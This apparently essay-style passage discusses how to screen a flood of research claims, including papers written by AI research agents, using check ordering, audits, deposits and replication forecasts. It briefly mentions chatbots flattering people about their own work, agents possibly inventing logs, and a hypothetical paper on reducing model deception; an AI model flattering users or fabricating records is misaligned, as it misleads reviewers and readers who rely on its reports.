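When a claim must pass several checks, the screener can save a lot of time by running them in the right order. Suppose one check takes six minutes and rejects 40% of claims, and another takes ten hours and rejects 80%. If the short check comes first, only 60% of claims need the long one, and the average time per claim is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.1 hours. In the opposite order, the average is 10 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 10 hours. The same claims survive either way, because a claim has to pass both checks.

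The general rule is to divide the time each check takes by its chance of rejecting the claim, and to start with the check that has the lowest result. If two checks take t₁ and t₂ hours and reject the claim with probabilities r₁ and r₂, running check 1 first takes t₁ + (1 − r₁)t₂ hours on average, and running check 2 first takes t₂ + (1 − r₂)t₁. The first total is smaller exactly when t₁/r₁ < t₂/r₂. Here the short check takes 0.25 hours per rejection and the long one takes 12.5.

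With three or more checks, the rule is exact only if they are independent. If they tend to reject the same claims, the screener should use each check's rejection rate among the claims that passed the earlier checks.

The rule doesn't account for accuracy, so a check that took a second and rejected every claim would always come first. The screener therefore has to decide which checks are worth running before ordering them, and should leave out any quick check that rejects many true claims.

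### A small queue

To see how the two rules work together, suppose four claims reach a reviewer in the same week. The figures are invented, and G and L are measured in days of other people's work.

| Claim | Chance it is true | G | L | Acceptance threshold | Hours for a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training setting saves 5% of computing time | 85% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| A cheap water test is as accurate as the standard one | 85% | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
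| A training method makes models far less deceptive | 15% | 200 | 1,800 | 90% | 20 |
| A new method tops a minor leaderboard | 30% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 8 |

The reviewer can accept the claim about the training setting immediately. The claim about the water test is just as likely to be true, but it needs checking because accepting it would do nine times as much harm if it were false as it would do good if it were true.

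The other three claims each need a full check, which we assume always gives the right answer. A six-minute look at the records can come first, and we assume it rejects some false claims but no true ones. For all three claims, the six-minute check takes less time per rejection than the full check.

| Claim | Chance of failing the six-minute check | Chance it is true if it passes | Average hours for both checks | Expected gain per hour |
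|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water test | 5% | 89% | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| Less deceptive models | 40% | 25% | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| Minor leaderboard | 30% | 43% | 5.7 | 0.1 |

The short check reduces the average total from 38 hours to about 27. None of the three claims would reach its threshold by passing the check, although the water test would come very close.

When there isn't time to check every claim, the last column can help the reviewer decide which to check first. It multiplies the probability that a claim is true by G, since the full check would let the reviewer accept a true claim, and divides by the average hours. The deception paper ranks first even though it is the least likely of the four to be true, and it would still rank first if G were half as large.

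The numbers will usually be guesses, but they only need to be accurate enough to put the papers in order. Here, the order is the same whether a reviewer thinks the deception paper is worth 100 days or 200.

### Asking for code, logs and the number of attempts

A conference can improve a reviewer's estimates by asking for better evidence. Avasthi proposes that arXiv fast-track papers that link their claims to data, code and other records that anyone can inspect, and let papers without such records wait for a closer look. Honest researchers produce most of these files anyway, so attaching them takes little extra work. Luo and colleagues found that the records also make the check more accurate.

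ICLR encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and reviewers don't have to look at it. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a statement disclosing whether AI helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, write proofs or interpret results, among other tasks. Authors are also responsible for any substantial falsehood that a model produces, and the conference may reject the paper for it.

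The statement shows which tasks an AI system did, but the policy's list doesn't cover how many times the authors ran the experiment. That number would often be more useful to a reviewer, because the best of 100 runs can look impressive even if the method is worthless. A form could ask for the number of runs, the number of methods tried and the rule for choosing the result in the paper. Authors could lie, but a false answer is easier to punish than an omission.

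Avasthi thinks convincing records are much harder to fake at scale than papers. This is probably true now, but if papers with logs are reviewed faster, people will have more reason to invent logs, so logs that the agent can't edit are safer. Some honest authors can't share their records because the data concern patients or belong to a company, so papers without records should go to a slower queue rather than be rejected.

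### Random audits

A conference could also check a small random sample of papers very thoroughly. An audit deters overclaiming if

(share of papers audited) × (chance that an audit finds the overclaim) × (penalty) > (benefit of overclaiming)

If a conference audits 5% of papers and finds 80% of the overclaims in them, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the benefit of overclaiming to deter it. A one-year ban may be severe enough for a researcher with a career to protect, but it hardly matters to someone who can open another account. Heavy penalties also make false alarms more harmful, so the auditor needs strong evidence before imposing a heavy penalty.

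Auditing even 1% of arXiv's September submissions would mean checking about 400 papers. If each paper took one working day, the audits would occupy roughly 20 people full time. A conference, or a company with a single research agent, could manage random audits more easily. They are worth doing even if they deter nobody, because they are the best way to estimate how many of a source's claims are true.

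### Deposits and fees

Charging authors for each submission makes mass submission expensive. Research agents in one study wrote papers for about $9 each, so a $100 fee would raise the cost of producing and submitting one about twelvefold. Some economics journals have charged submission fees for decades. IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission.

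A fee costs the same for a true claim as for a false one. A deposit that authors get back if their paper passes a check targets false claims better. If the check catches 80% of false claims and wrongly fails 10% of true ones, a $100 deposit costs an average of $80 for a false claim and $10 for a true one.

Deposits only work if the check is accurate. The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers that came with code, data and trained models. If authors lost their deposits whenever that agent failed, honest authors would lose at least half the money on average. Any payment is also harder to afford for a student or a researcher in a poor country than for a company. Waiving the charge for each author's first paper avoids much of this unfairness, but it also gives paper mills a reason to submit under many names.

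### Judging the author instead of the work

An author's record is quick to look up and informative. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among the authors. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were about half as likely to be accepted as papers whose authors included a member of the program committee. But the chairs write that many were excellent.

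A ban on such papers would have reduced the reviewers' workload by up to a fifth, but by a rough estimate from these figures, it would also have removed about 9% of the accepted papers. These papers made up a fifth of submissions and were accepted at about 38% (0.75 × 0.5) of the rate for other submissions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of merit, and reviewers can miss good work by newcomers. The limit of one paper per newcomer does less harm than a ban would.

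A track record is most useful when it covers the same source and the same kind of claim. A research agent's audited record is a better guide to its next paper than a professor's reputation is to a paper the professor's agent wrote.

Using software to detect AI-written text is another way of judging a paper by its source. According to NeurIPS (2026), which tried one such detector on its position papers, audits found that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts. At that rate, if people had written all of arXiv's September papers, the detector would wrongly flag at most about 40 of them. But even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, so it could flag a sound experiment whose write-up a language model had polished and pass an invented one that a person had written up.

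### Forecasting which results will replicate

Researchers have also used prediction markets and surveys to try to predict which findings will replicate before anyone repeats the work. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that might pay $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents then means the traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. In a survey, experts state their probabilities and the researchers average them.

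*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects that had used both prediction markets and surveys to forecast whether 103 findings from the social and behavioral sciences would replicate. About half did. Market prices predicted the right outcome for 73% of the findings. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey answers, so the surveys were nearly as informative, and they are much easier to run.

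Statistical models do about as well. Altmejd and colleagues (2019) trained models on features of the original studies, such as sample size and p-value, and correctly predicted 70% of replication outcomes for studies not used in training. People without a background in social science can also do better than chance. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) found that they were right 59% of the time from a short description of the study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

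If a forecast is right 73% of the time and its errors are equally common in both directions, a favorable one multiplies the odds that a claim holds up by about 2.7. That would raise the deception paper's probability from 15% to about 32%, which is enough to change its place in a queue but nowhere near enough to accept or reject it.

These forecasts covered published studies by human researchers, in fields with a long history of replication. They may not be as accurate for papers by research agents, whose faults are often invisible in the manuscript. Markets also need enough traders, and someone has to repeat the studies to settle the bets. Repeating a random few and refunding the bets on the rest can reduce that work. For thousands of papers a month, a survey or a model is more practical, with markets reserved for the most important claims.

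### Asking authors to check first

The check that takes the least expert time is one that authors run before submitting. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, offers a procedure for people who believe that a chatbot has helped them make a breakthrough. It lists the usual signs of a mistake: the person has no published research in the area, takes the chatbot's word that the work is important, and has a theory that combines several fields and uses many new terms.

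The first step takes a few minutes. The author decides how much weight to give a leading model's answer, then gives a summary of the project to that model, which must have no memory of the earlier conversations. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis of whether the project is valid and new, and whether the mathematics is right. It omits that the project is the author's own, because models tend to encourage people about their own work. The author should not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away.

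The second step is to turn the idea into a specific prediction, register it publicly and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Authors whose ideas pass both steps should then write the shortest, clearest version they can, link to the data and the model's evaluation, and politely ask for feedback.

Commenting on the post, Charlie Steiner objected that the second step is too strict. Scientists can do good work without a hypothesis, for example by building new equipment, or without a new experiment, by explaining existing results. eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that anyone who had been fooled would use an exception as an excuse. The step is good advice for an author with an untested theory of physics, but a journal that required it would reject some legitimate work.

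The procedure takes none of experts' time, so it should come before any check that does. It can't replace those checks, because the people who most need the advice may be the least willing to follow it, and authors who want a favorable answer can try one model after another until they get it. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a favorable answer unless the author reports how many models they asked.

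The post's title is now more dated than its procedure, because AI systems have since helped solve many famous problems in mathematics. eggsyntax had already added that a language model's involvement is not enough reason to dismiss an idea.

### True claims that screening turns away

Most of these filters disadvantage outsiders. People without a record may face tighter limits, can't easily get an endorsement and may not be able to afford a fee. Yet outsiders sometimes make major discoveries. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, sent a leading mathematics journal a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The journal accepted it in about five weeks. The proof was clearly written and specialists could check it, so Zhang's lack of a record hardly mattered. Outsiders have a harder time in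 fields where claims can't be checked so decisively.

Unusual results are also at risk, because a strange result looks much like a mistake. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in an alloy that accepted crystal theory ruled out. A journal rejected the first paper about it, and some eminent chemists dismissed the finding for years. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Doubting the result was reasonable at first, but that doubt was a reason to repeat the measurement, which other laboratories could do. Reviewers who reject a paper only because its result is surprising should have to name the error they suspect and a test that would reveal it.

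Claims that take many hours to check can go unchecked even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose the full check of the deception paper took 2,000 hours instead of 20. The expected gain per hour would be about 0.025, well below that of the minor leaderboard. A reviewer who always picked the highest value per hour would never check the paper, and whole fields that depend on long trials or rare equipment could stay at the back of the queue permanently. One remedy is to reserve part of the reviewing time, perhaps a fifth, for important claims that take long to check. Another is to look for a quicker test of one part of the claim, such as a fresh analysis of the raw data.

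Screeners can't learn how many true claims they reject unless they check some of the rejected papers. They could check a random sample as thoroughly as they check accepted papers. The sample has to be fairly large. If a screener rejected 5,000 claims and found no true ones in a random sample of 60, then by the rule of three, up to about 5% of the rejected claims, or 250, could still be true. When each check takes a lot of expert time, it makes sense to sample more heavily from the rejected claims that would matter most if true.

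An appeal is another safeguard, provided that it goes to a new reviewer and the author has to supply new evidence. If no new evidence were required, authors could keep appealing the same claim, and almost any claim would pass after enough attempts.

### Holding a claim as unverified

A screener doesn't have to accept or reject a claim immediately. Waiting does almost no harm if a check will be available in a month and little depends on the result before then. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Mark Hahnel (2026) argues for this approach to publishing in general. Hahnel would make the status of each contribution visible and keep it attached wherever the work goes, instead of limiting who can publish.

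*The Evolution of Preprints* (telescoper, 2026) reports that the astronomer Luigi Bedin has proposed dividing arXiv into two levels, one for papers that have passed peer review and one for discussion drafts, which readers could choose to ignore. This would save reading time, but peer review is a poor dividing line for screening, because a peer-reviewed paper may contain an experiment that nobody has repeated, while a draft may come with a complete formal proof. It would be more informative to label each paper with the checks it has and hasn't passed, such as "code rerun by an outside group" or "no independent replication".

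Holding a claim can do harm too, because a useful method may sit unused and an author may lose a job or a grant while waiting. "Unverified" can also become a polite rejection if nobody has promised to do the next check. The screener should therefore write on the label what evidence would settle the question, who will look for it and when the screener will review the decision. If nobody is willing to do the work, the screener should write that on the label too.

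People can sometimes use an unverified claim on a small scale. If a developer tries the method from the deception paper on a closely monitored internal model, a mistake does much less damage than it would in a public release. If this reduces L from nine times G to equal to G, the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. The trial also produces new evidence. This approach only works if the developer can stop the trial and undo its effects.

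While a claim is on hold, any announcement of it should be limited to what the evidence shows. For the invented paper, a company could write: "An AI agent reports that a new training method reduced a model's deceptive answers from 20% to 2% in one test based on a card game. This was the best of ten runs, and nobody outside the company has repeated the result." This is less exciting than "AI solves deception", but it would still be accurate if the next group found a drop to only 15%.

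The qualification has to be in the headline or the first sentence, because many people will read no further. The wording should not suggest that an "unverified" claim is probably false or that a "promising" one is probably true. If the screener has a probability, it is clearer to give the number and say which checks it depends on. When a later check changes the answer, the company should publish the correction everywhere it made the original announcement.
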